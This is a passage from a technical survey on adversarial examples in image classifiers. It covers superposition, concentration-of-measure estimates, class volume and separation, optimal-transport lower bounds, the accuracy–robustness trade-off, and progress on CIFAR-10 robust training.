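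If a network's confidence changes continuously, a small enough change to any input in the region keeps the confidence above 90%. The region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense, however robust the network is. The participation ratio measures how the variation is spread out, and a robust network could match the low dimension of photographs only in this looser sense of "dimension".

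### Features that share neurons

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a rival explanation. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. This works well when few features are present at once, because each interferes only slightly with the others. But an adversary can activate many features a little, so that their interference adds up on one target. The fragile network with one unit per class fails in much the same way.

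They tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack, except at a stage where features share a direction in opposite pairs and vulnerability dropped. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, features interfered with each other about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

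Making features rarer also changes the data, so this test does not isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in the data should, if anything, make the networks look more robust. Their results for adversarial training avoid this problem because they compare networks on the same data.

On real images, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether making a network more robust reduces its superposition. They took ResNet18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different budgets, and measured how well a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the networks' internal activity from a small number of features. Reconstruction was better for the more robust networks, which suggests less superposition. But their activity might also be easier to reconstruct simply because robust networks pass on less detail from the image. Gorton and Lewis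 acknowledge that they have no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it would make an image classifier more robust.

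## Whether real images are spread out enough for the geometric proofs

The geometric proofs assume either that nearly every input lies close to every region of moderate size (concentration of measure) or that each class spreads over a large part of the input space (a low density cap). Tests on samples of real images have so far given evidence against both assumptions. Yet networks become easier to fool as images get larger, as the proofs would predict.

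### Searching for the region that expands least

The theorem by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody covers every classifier that misclassifies at least a share α of inputs. An adversary succeeds on every input within the perturbation budget of an error, so the robust error is the probability of the error region after expanding it by that budget. The lowest possible robust error is therefore the smallest probability that any region with a probability of at least α can have after this expansion. If this minimum is close to 1, no such classifier can be robust. If it is barely larger than α, concentration of measure hardly limits robustness.

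Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to estimate this smallest expansion. Because the distribution of photographs is unknown, they counted images in a sample instead of calculating probabilities. They also searched only regions with a simple form, since checking every possible region is impossible. For ℓ∞ changes, each region is everything outside a set of T boxes, and for ℓ2 changes, it is a union of T balls.

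The regions have to be simple because a very flexible region could wind between the sampled images, so that its expansion contained few of them but many new ones. The expansions have to be simple too, which is a separate requirement because a family of regions with a small VC dimension can have expansions with a large one. When the researchers tried regions defined by a neural network, the estimates were much worse for new images than for the images used in the search.

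They prove that the smallest expansion in the sample converges to the true value as the number of boxes, T, increases, if the number of images grows at least as fast as T⁴. For CIFAR-10 at the benchmark budget of 8/255, they got the best results with 40 boxes, which makes T⁴ about 2.6 million, while CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images. Another version of the theorem needs only T² images but converges more slowly. Both versions describe a limit and assume that the search finds the best region of the given form, which the actual search method cannot guarantee.

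For ℓ∞ changes, the search begins with the images that have the closest neighbours. It groups them into T clusters, puts a box around each cluster, and treats everything outside the boxes as the error region. It keeps errors out of dense clusters because an error inside one would put the whole cluster within the adversary's reach. The researchers adjusted the number of clustered images until about a share α of all the images lay outside the boxes, then used other images to measure the region and its expansion.

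On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that held 5.9% of images and expanded to 18.1%. A network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained had an ordinary error of 12.7% and a robust error of 53%. A region about the size of that ordinary error expanded from 14.2% to only 29.2%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the figures were much closer, at 8.3% for the region and 10.7% for the trained network. Mahloujifar and colleagues took this to mean that the MNIST network was already close to the limit.

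Sampling error aside, these estimates can be too high but not too low, because any region the search finds gives only an upper bound on the smallest expansion. The figure of 29.2% means that the robust error made unavoidable by concentration of measure is at most about 29.2%, and possibly far less. It doesn't show that every classifier with this much ordinary error has a robust error of at least 29.2%. In one place the paper calls the figure an estimated lower bound on the robust error of existing classifiers, which is right only if the search found the best region. A low estimate is therefore good evidence against concentration of measure, but a high one may only mean that the search failed.

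### A better search with half-spaces

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary. They had extended the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to ℓ∞ changes and to Gaussian data that varies more in some directions than in others. In several of these cases, a half-space provably expands least.

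Half-spaces are also easy to work with, because expanding one only moves its boundary. A half-space contains the images whose weighted sum of pixel values falls on one side of a cutoff. An ℓ∞ change of ε can alter that sum by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A good half-space therefore uses a sum that varies widely between images but has small weights in total. Prescott and colleagues started with the principal components of the images, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then raised the weights to various powers and kept the half-space with the smallest expansion.

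They checked both methods on lists of 784 standard normal numbers, where the true answer is known. With a budget of 1, the smallest possible expansion of a 5% region is 26.0%. The half-space search found 26.4%, but the search with boxes found only 89.8%. The table shows the size of each region before and after expansion:

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal numbers, 1.0 | 6.2% → 89.8% | 5.2% → 26.4% |
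| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.9% → 18.1% | 5.2% → 6.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.2% → 7.2% | 1.3% → 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | 6.1% → 17.5% | 5.2% → 8.0% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 8.8% → 10.2% | 5.2% → 5.6% |

For CIFAR-10, the estimated limit on robust accuracy rose from about 82% to nearly 94%. A better search could raise this limit only slightly, because an expansion always contains the original region, so the smallest expansion of a 5% region must lie between 5% and about 6.3%. The MNIST network that had seemed close to the limit was in fact far from it, with a robust error of 10.7% compared with less than 2% for the half-space. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure does not explain why robust classifiers for these image collections are so hard to find.

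The conclusion holds for the ℓ∞ budget, but the ℓ∞ result is a poor test of whether photographs are spread out, because even images spread perfectly evenly over the cube would have produced a low figure. For example, a classifier that errs only when an image's first number is above 0.948 errs on 5.2% of these evenly spread images, and an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 raises this to only 8.3%.

The ℓ2 results are more informative. Using a union of balls and a budget of 0.49, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 region that expanded from 5.1% to 5.8%. If the images were spread evenly over the cube, every region of that size would expand to at least 34%, by the Gaussian argument behind the cube theorem. At twice the budget, the region they found expanded to 6.6%, compared with at least 80% for evenly spread images.

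The 6.3% figure also applies to larger photographs that look like CIFAR-10 images when shrunk, even though the proofs predict that the problem gets worse in higher dimension. Any region of small images defines a region of large ones, made up of the large images that fall in the small region when shrunk by averaging blocks of pixels. An ℓ∞ change of ε alters each block's average by at most ε, so the region of large images expands no more than the region of small ones.

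### Errors that a real classifier would make

A classifier that errs only in the region with the smallest expansion may be very different from one that a learner would produce. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) illustrates this with two bell-shaped classes on either side of a boundary. It proves that the region that expands least is at the end of one class farthest from the other. Any sensible learner would get those inputs right and make its mistakes near the boundary. The search for the region that expands least ignores labels, so reassigning them all at random would not change its result.

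They therefore looked only at regions where people disagree about the labels. A dataset called CIFAR-10H records the labels that many people gave to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any other label)

Label uncertainty ranges from 0 to 2. An image officially labeled "cat" scores 0.2 if 90% of people say it is a cat and 10% say it is a dog. It scores 1.4 if only 30% say cat and 70% say dog, in which case the official label is probably wrong. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1, but the images that the leading robust networks got wrong had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23.

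Zhang and Evans repeated the search, but only for regions with an average score of at least 0.17. For classifiers with at least 8% ordinary error, this restriction lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%.

The new limit applies only to classifiers whose errors are at least this ambiguous. Zhang and Evans took the threshold from existing networks, so a future classifier with different errors could exceed 82%. The estimate also still errs on the low side, because the search used only 5,000 images and a union of boxes, and boxes had performed badly on the standard normal data. A better search might find an ambiguous region that expands less, which would raise the limit. Even if 82% is the correct limit from geometry and ambiguous labels together, the best network is 16 percentage points below it.

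Ambiguous images account for some failures. Zhang and Evans let an adversarially trained network skip the 2% of test images with the highest label uncertainty. Its robust accuracy on the rest was 60.4%, up from 59.5%. Had the network failed on every skipped image, the figure would have been 60.7%, the maximum possible, so it was robust on only about 15% of them. A deployed classifier could not use this method directly, because the images it receives will not have human labels. Zhang and Evans also tried to identify ambiguous images from a network's confidence, but the results did not match human judgements well.

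All these estimates concern classifiers that make some errors on ordinary inputs. They do not test the cube theorem, which also covers perfect classifiers and depends on how much of the cube each class fills.

### How little of the cube an image class fills

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the volume of image classes at several resolutions. They used three collections:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds, 300 for each of 15 kinds.
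- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food, 500 for each of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures from ten AI image generators, and the task is to identify the generator.

Each picture was shrunk to 32 × 32, 48 × 48, 64 × 64 and 96 × 96 pixels, so the number of dimensions rises from 3,072 to 27,648 while the content stays the same. Comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10 would change the content as well.

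For each class and resolution, they found the principal components of the images and drew the smallest box, with its sides along those directions, that contained every image. A box aligned with the pixels would have been much too large. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so images cluster around diagonal lines, and a tilted box fits them more closely. The localisation rate λ then follows from

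volume of the box = exp(−λn)

where n is the number of dimensions. The typical width of the box in one direction is exp(−λ), on a scale where the full range of a pixel value is 1. The table gives the average rate for a single class and the rate for each whole collection:

| | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, one class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all classes | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
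| Food-30, one class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, all classes | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, one class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the typical width falls from 0.45 at the lowest resolution to 0.05 at the highest. The volume shrinks at an increasing rate, which is faster than the constant rate localisation requires.

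Most of this localisation is common to all the pictures in a collection. At 96 × 96, the rate for all of VegSeed is 2.31, and restricting the box to one kind of seed adds only 0.60. Smoothness probably explains much of the common part, because a pixel in a detailed photograph adds little information beyond its neighbours. The common localisation is enough to undermine the cube theorem, but it does not separate the classes.

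### Why the cube bound then gives no limit

A class that fits in a box of volume exp(−λn) must have a density cap U of at least exp(λn). Let γ be the mean squared change per number, which is ε²/n for an ℓ2 budget of ε. At best, the simple form of the cube theorem then guarantees that the share of unsafe images is at least

1 − exp(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ))

If λ is larger than πγ, the exponential term is very large and the bound is far below zero. The theorem can guarantee something about VegSeed at 32 × 32 only if γ exceeds 0.80/π, or about 0.25. In the experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, successful attacks typically needed a γ between about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶.

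A mean squared change of 0.25 is enough to move every pixel value by half its range, which can turn any image into the same uniform grey. It follows, without any theorem, that no classifier could be robust on more than one class with that budget. At 96 × 96, the threshold rises to 0.93, close to the change needed to turn a completely black image white.

### How reliable the volumes are

The volume estimates use very few independent images. A class with 300 photographs varies in at most 299 directions, so a box around it in 27,648 dimensions has no volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore produced at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe this as a numerical device and do not claim that the altered images represent the whole class. The narrowest sides of the box contribute most to λ, and their widths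 may therefore depend more on how the researchers altered the images than on how much real seeds differ.

Even 30,000 independent pictures would be barely enough at the highest resolution. When a sample is only slightly larger than the number of dimensions, its narrowest principal components look narrower than they are. For Gaussian data, a standard formula gives an effect on λ of about 0.4 at 96 × 96 and 0.03 at 32 × 32. This difference could explain nearly a fifth of the rise from 0.80 to 2.91, and reusing the same originals probably explains more.

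The researchers also did not check whether new photographs would fall inside the boxes, and many probably would not. If images varied independently along 27,648 directions chosen in advance, a new image would have about an 84% chance of falling outside the range of 30,000 earlier ones in at least one direction. A larger box would solve this problem, and doubling its width in every direction would lower λ by only 0.69.

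Other errors instead make the estimated rate too low. The images in a class may form a curved or hollow cloud that fills only a tiny fraction of its box, so the box overstates their volume.

The exact rates, and how fast they rise with resolution, are therefore uncertain, but the conclusion about the cube theorem is much safer. The network that withstood the largest changes, for VegSeed at 64 × 64, failed on 90% of its correctly classified images at a γ of 0.00067. The theorem can guarantee something at that γ only if λ is below about 0.0023. The estimate for that resolution is 1.82, nearly 800 times larger, and no plausible error in the method could account for the difference.

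### Attacks still get easier at higher resolution

The theorem's assumption fails for these images, so the theorem does not apply to them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore tested how trained networks behave as resolution rises. They used four kinds of network, including the widely used ResNet-50 and a small classifier on top of CLIP's image features. They trained each kind in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of every input, and with denoising of every input. They repeated this for three image collections at four resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, which produced 192 networks, each trained at a single resolution.

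The table gives the mean squared change that was enough to fool the most robust network at each resolution on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The ℓ2 lengths are √(nγ):

| | VegSeed | Food-30 | ResynthDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | 6.7×10⁻⁴ | 3.2×10⁻⁴ | 7.1×10⁻⁵ |
| Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | 4.3×10⁻⁵ | 5.7×10⁻⁵ | 3.3×10⁻⁶ |
| ℓ2 length, 64 × 64 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
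| ℓ2 length, 400 × 400 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 1.3 |

As the number of dimensions rose 39-fold, the mean squared change fell in every collection, but the total ℓ2 length grew. If a fixed ℓ2 length had been enough at every resolution, as the cube theorem implies for classes with a fixed density cap, the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold. If robustness had scaled as it can for the enlarged digits, the mean squared change would not have fallen at all. It actually fell by a factor of about 6 to 22, between these two cases. Whether the networks became less robust therefore depends on whether the adversary's budget should grow with the image. For a person looking at the picture, the change per pixel is arguably the better measure.

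Food-30 gives the cleanest comparison, because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at every resolution. For the other two collections, the best type of network changed between resolutions, and part of the fall may come from that change. Adversarial training did not remove the trend, but this study used an unusual version that attacked each image only until the network got it wrong, instead of using the full strength of a fixed budget. A stronger training method might give different figures.

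Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks, in which the adversary wants a particular wrong label. If every label covers at least a tenth of the cube, the adversary needs an extra ℓ2 distance of only about 0.86, whatever the dimension, so the extra change per number shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. This theorem needs the same density cap and fails for the same reason, but the networks still behaved roughly as it would predict. For VegSeed, a targeted attack needed on average 3.8 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one at 64 × 64 pixels, and 2.3 times at 400 × 400. For Food-30 the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6, but for ResynthDB it fell at first and then rose to 3.9.

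These results reopen the question of what role dimension plays, because vulnerability increases with it even where the standard explanation does not apply. They do not show that the proofs apply to real images, since the proofs concern every possible classifier and the experiments cover only 192. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues see strong evidence of a "curse of dimensionality", but leave open whether it comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the design of deep networks.

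A simple construction suggests that the networks are at least partly responsible for the greater fragility on larger images. Someone with a 256 × 256 food photograph could average each 4 × 4 block of pixels and give the result to the 64 × 64 network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an adversary altering the large photograph would need at least as large a change per number as one attacking the small network directly. For Food-30, that is about 3.6 times the change that was enough to fool the best 256 × 256 network. Averaging would lose fine detail and perhaps some ordinary accuracy, and the researchers made their small images by a slightly different method. But if the small network's robustness carries over, the larger network did not have to be more fragile just because its images had more pixels.

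## Whether classes are far enough apart for accuracy and robustness together

Image classes fill very little of the space of possible images, but they may still lie close together. If an adversary can turn a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog into the same image, no classifier can label both correctly under attack. A robust classifier may then have to misclassify some images that an ordinary classifier gets right, which would make it less accurate.

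*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks that classify ImageNet photographs and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. On one of its fitted curves, the ℓ∞ change needed to fool a network falls by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. But this is a correlation among existing networks, and the cause could be the data or the training.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

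In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task where the data itself causes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other features is the label times a small number η, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

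Suppose there are 3,072 of these weak features and η is 0.054. Each weak feature alone predicts the label correctly 52% of the time, but their average is right 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.108, lets the adversary shift every weak feature to look as if it came from the opposite class. The average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same budget cannot change the sign of the first feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

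No combination of the features avoids the conflict. An input whose first feature is +1 but whose weak features look negative could come from either class. It could be one of the 5% of unaltered negatives whose first feature is wrong, or one of the 95% of positives that look like this after the adversary shifts their weak features. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases. If it outputs −1, it gets the 5% of negatives right and the 95% of attacked positives wrong, so each gain in ordinary accuracy lowers robust accuracy by 19 times as much.

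In general, if the first feature is right with probability p, a classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 the limits are:

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |

The argument works only if the weak features are small compared with the budget. With a budget of 0.01, their average would still be right 99.3% of the time under attack. The robust feature must also sometimes be wrong, because otherwise a classifier could use it alone and make no errors. More training data would not help, since the limit applies even to someone who knows the distribution exactly. In the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues, by contrast, enough data brings both kinds of error close to zero.

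Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into ordinary error and boundary error, which is the probability that the classifier gets an input right but an allowed change would fool it. In the example, the classifier that averages the weak features has an ordinary error of 0.1% and a boundary error of 99.7%. The classifier that uses only the first feature has an ordinary error of 5% and no boundary error. The split applies to every classifier, including one where both parts are zero, so it does not prove that accuracy and robustness must conflict. The training method TRADES is based on this split and adds a penalty, weighted by β, to the ordinary training objective when an allowed change alters the network's output.

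### The lowest robust error of any classifier

If two distributions are known, we can calculate exactly how much error an adversary can force. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) starts from the fact that two inputs conflict if they are at most 2ε apart, because the adversary can move both to their midpoint.

Suppose the data consists of four equally likely points on a line, with cats at 0 and 3 and dogs at 1 and 10. We find the limit by pairing as many cats as possible with conflicting dogs, using each animal at most once. A classifier must fail on at least one animal in each pair.

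| Budget | Conflicts (cat, dog) | Most pairs | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | (0, 1), (3, 1) | 1 | 25% |
| 3.5 | (0, 1), (3, 1), (3, 10) | 2 | 50% |

At a budget of 1, the dog at 1 conflicts with both cats, but the classifier can give up that dog and get the other three animals right. For two classes, the smallest number of examples a classifier has to give up always equals the largest number of conflicting pairs that have no example in common.

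For continuous distributions, the pairing becomes an optimal transport problem. The transport cost of moving probability from one class to the other is 0 for distances up to 2ε and 1 for longer distances. If C is the lowest average cost and the classes are equally common, the lowest possible robust error is (1 − C)/2. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a simpler proof of essentially the same formula. Unlike the concentration theorems, the formula doesn't require the classifier to make errors on ordinary inputs, so it also limits classifiers that are perfect on them.

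Bhagoji and colleagues solve the problem for two bell-shaped classes with opposite means. If the noise is the same in every feature, the best classifier against an ℓ∞ adversary ignores every feature whose mean is smaller than the budget and reduces the weight of the others. Suppose one feature has a mean of 2, another 3,072 have a mean of 0.054, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1:

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust error, ℓ∞ budget 0.1 |
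|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack (uses all features) | 0.02% | 86% |
| Best under attack (uses the strong feature) | 2.3% | 2.9% |

Whether accuracy and robustness conflict depends on how the adversary measures distance. For this data, the same classifier is best against an ℓ2 adversary at every perturbation budget, so there is no trade-off.

### Limits calculated from real images

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the formula to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 (cats and horses in CIFAR-10). For ℓ∞ changes, the limit was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, which is enough to turn every image the same grey.

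For ℓ2 changes, the limit rises with the budget, but adversarially trained networks did worse than the limit made unavoidable. The gap grew with the budget and was especially large for CIFAR-10. Training stopped working beyond a budget of about 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 was the hardest dataset for the networks even though its classes were the best separated. Reducing every classifier to guessing took a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two.

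Pydi and Jog also calculated limits for SVHN and for augmented versions of the datasets. They stress that some limits are above zero, so perfect robust accuracy is impossible even on the training images. Whether a limit is above zero depends on the budget, however. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports that both transport papers found a limit of zero at the usual budgets.

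With more than two classes, counting the pairs that an adversary can make look identical is no longer enough to determine the best achievable accuracy. Suppose a cat, a dog and a ship are equally likely, and the adversary can make any two of them look identical but not all three. A classifier that picks at random between the two possible classes is right half of the time, while a classifier that always labels the same image the same way can be right for only one of the three. If the adversary can make all three look identical, no classifier can be right more than a third of the time.

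Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extended the calculation to such cases. The larger conflicts made little difference to the estimated limit. For example, the CIFAR-10 training set has about 3 million three-way and 10 million four-way conflicts at an ℓ2 budget of 3, but including them did not change the estimate.

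The gap between a trained network's robust error and the lower limit on that error was larger for three classes than earlier work had found for two. On planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, a network trained with TRADES had a robust error of about 60% at a perturbation budget where the limit was close to zero. A classifier that always gave the same answer would have an error of 67%. Larger networks helped only slightly, and only at small budgets.

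For all ten classes, the limit was zero at every budget in this table:

| Dataset and ℓ2 budget | Error of the best certified model |
|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.52 | 27% |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.0 | 80% |

These figures exaggerate the gap because certified accuracy is only a lower bound on robust accuracy. The limit also applies to a fixed set of training images, and a classifier could reach it by memorising them.

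### Measured distances between classes

A limit of zero for a set of images means that no two images from different classes are within twice the budget of each other. Yang and colleagues measured these distances directly for four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes:

| | Usual budget | Twice the budget | Two training images | Test and training image |
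|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The smallest distance between classes exceeds twice the perturbation budget by a factor of about 1.5 for SVHN and 18 for Restricted ImageNet. Yang and colleagues left out a handful of images from these two datasets, mostly duplicates with conflicting labels.

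They then proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when the classes are separated. Like the strong localisation theorem of Pal and colleagues, the proof needs a gap of twice the budget, so any two classes must be at least 2r apart. For each class, the classifier calculates the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of that class and divides it by r. It then chooses the class with the lowest score.

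A photograph of a cat has a score of 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for every other class. A change of length r can raise the "cat" score to at most 1 and lower the others to no less than 1, so any smaller change leaves the answer correct. The scores are also smooth, since no score changes by more than 1/r per unit of distance. If the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes held for all possible photographs of those classes, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

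Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They object that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' task are not separated, because the first feature is sometimes wrong and Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large. They add that the theorem applies only if the budget is at least twice the size of the weak features.

### What distances in a sample can show

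The theorem depends on the distance between the full classes, including images that nobody has collected. A sample can make this distance look much larger than it is, as in Tsipras and colleagues' task. Among 50,000 random inputs with 3,072 weak features, the closest two from opposite classes are typically about 3.8 apart in ℓ∞ distance, because at least one of the noise terms nearly always differs by that much. This is about 18 times the required separation of 0.216 (twice the budget of 0.108), so the task passes the separation test as easily as Restricted ImageNet. The transport limit computed from the sample would be zero, but the true limit is 5%.

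Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. They argue that close images from different classes must be rare because none appear in the test sets, so they expect high robust accuracy to be possible on those sets. The example contradicts the inference that close pairs must be rare if none appear in a sample. Its samples contain no close pairs, yet the classes overlap so much after an attack that every classifier fails on at least 5% of inputs. An input can be close to many possible members of another class even if the sample contains none of them.

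Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than this noise, so a sample of them should be more informative, but the smallest distance between classes still shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Salvatore and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour method to estimate that one class of CIFAR-10 photographs has about 20 dimensions. If two classes overlapped on a surface of that dimension, halving the smallest distance would take roughly 1,000 times as many images. Reducing it from 0.212 to twice the budget would take about 200,000 times as many, or ten billion images.

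The MNIST distances are also a poor guide to where people would see a different digit. The closest test and training digits from different classes are 0.812 apart, so by this measure a change of up to about 0.4 should leave a test digit in its own class. But when Tramèr and colleagues made changes of that size, people usually saw a different digit. Such altered digits may never occur in ordinary handwriting, in which case they do not affect the distance between the natural classes. Still, they show that the nearest image people would assign to another class can be much closer than the nearest one in the dataset.

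Separation also does not guarantee that an accurate and robust classifier can be learned from training images. The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible cat and dog. With only training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can mislabel a new cat that is far from every training dog but even farther from every training cat.

### Why trained networks still lose accuracy

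Yang and colleagues first included the CIFAR-10 test images in training to check whether networks of a standard design could be both accurate and robust on them. One such network classified all 10,000 images correctly and withstood a ten-step attack at 8/255 on 99.99% of them. A lack of capacity therefore does not explain failures on these images, but memorising them is much easier than classifying new ones.

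Networks trained in the usual way did far worse on new images. The results for CIFAR-10 at the same budget were:

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 93.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |
| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 96.6% | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% |

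Adversarial training lowered test accuracy by about ten percentage points but barely lowered training accuracy. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to poor generalisation, along with some methods' failure to make networks smooth enough. Their results with dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, support this explanation. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES with β = 3 raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%, so at least part of the loss was avoidable. The benefit was less consistent on CIFAR-10, where dropout slightly lowered the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

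Network size also matters. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, TRADES with β = 6 lowered the ordinary accuracy of a small network from 99.2% to 97.5%. A larger network reached 99.6% with TRADES, compared with 99.5% after ordinary training, and withstood attacks on 98.7% of test images. This fits Nakkiran's view that robustness conflicts with simplicity. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites that view as an alternative to blaming adversarial training itself.

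Tsipras and colleagues interpret the effect of data differently. In their experiments, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, particularly on MNIST. With more images the advantage disappeared, and robust networks became less accurate than ordinary ones. An inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness would produce this pattern, because ordinary training can make better use of weak features as data increases. But the pattern could also occur if robust training needs more images than these datasets contain. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* favors the second explanation.

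The trade-off still appears in practice. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained two sizes of network on CIFAR-10 and found that giving robustness more weight raised robust accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy in both. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the trade-off as hard to handle. Researchers are still designing methods to reduce it, as in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) and *Robust Alignment* (2026).

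A trade-off within one method may come from the method rather than the data. Robey also reports a method that beat earlier ones on CIFAR-10 in both ordinary and robust accuracy, so those earlier methods had not reached any inherent limit. If photographs do impose a limit, researchers should eventually be unable to improve both accuracies together. The transport calculations do not show where that would happen, because at the usual budgets they give a limit of zero for any sample without close pairs.

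## What robust training has achieved with more data, compute and size

The transport calculations don't rule out a classifier that withstands every attack on the CIFAR-10 images at the usual budgets. But the best trained network on the public leaderboard withstands attacks on only about 75% of test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, up from 44% in 2018. The methods researchers used to achieve this improvement, and the resources they needed, are evidence about which of the four explanations is right.

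### Training and testing

Adversarial training looks for network weights θ that keep the loss (the penalty for wrong or unsure answers) low on the worst allowed version of each training image:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Nobody can find the worst change exactly, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent, which starts from a small random change. For every number in the image, it calculates whether raising or lowering that number would increase the loss, and shifts the number by 2/255 in that direction. If the total change to any number exceeds 8/255, it cuts the change back to 8/255. After ten steps, the network trains on the changed image.

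Testing needs a stronger attack than training does. The standard choice is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks that need no tuning for each network. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes it as reliable over a large set of published networks, and RobustBench uses it to rank entries. An AutoAttack score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

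### The record

The table shows how the best results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 developed:

| Year | Main change | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training with a multi-step attack | 87% | 44% |
| 2020 | Larger network, better training settings | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | Better image generator | 93.3% | 70.7% |
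| 2024 | Still larger network, 500 million training samples | 93.7% | 73.7% |
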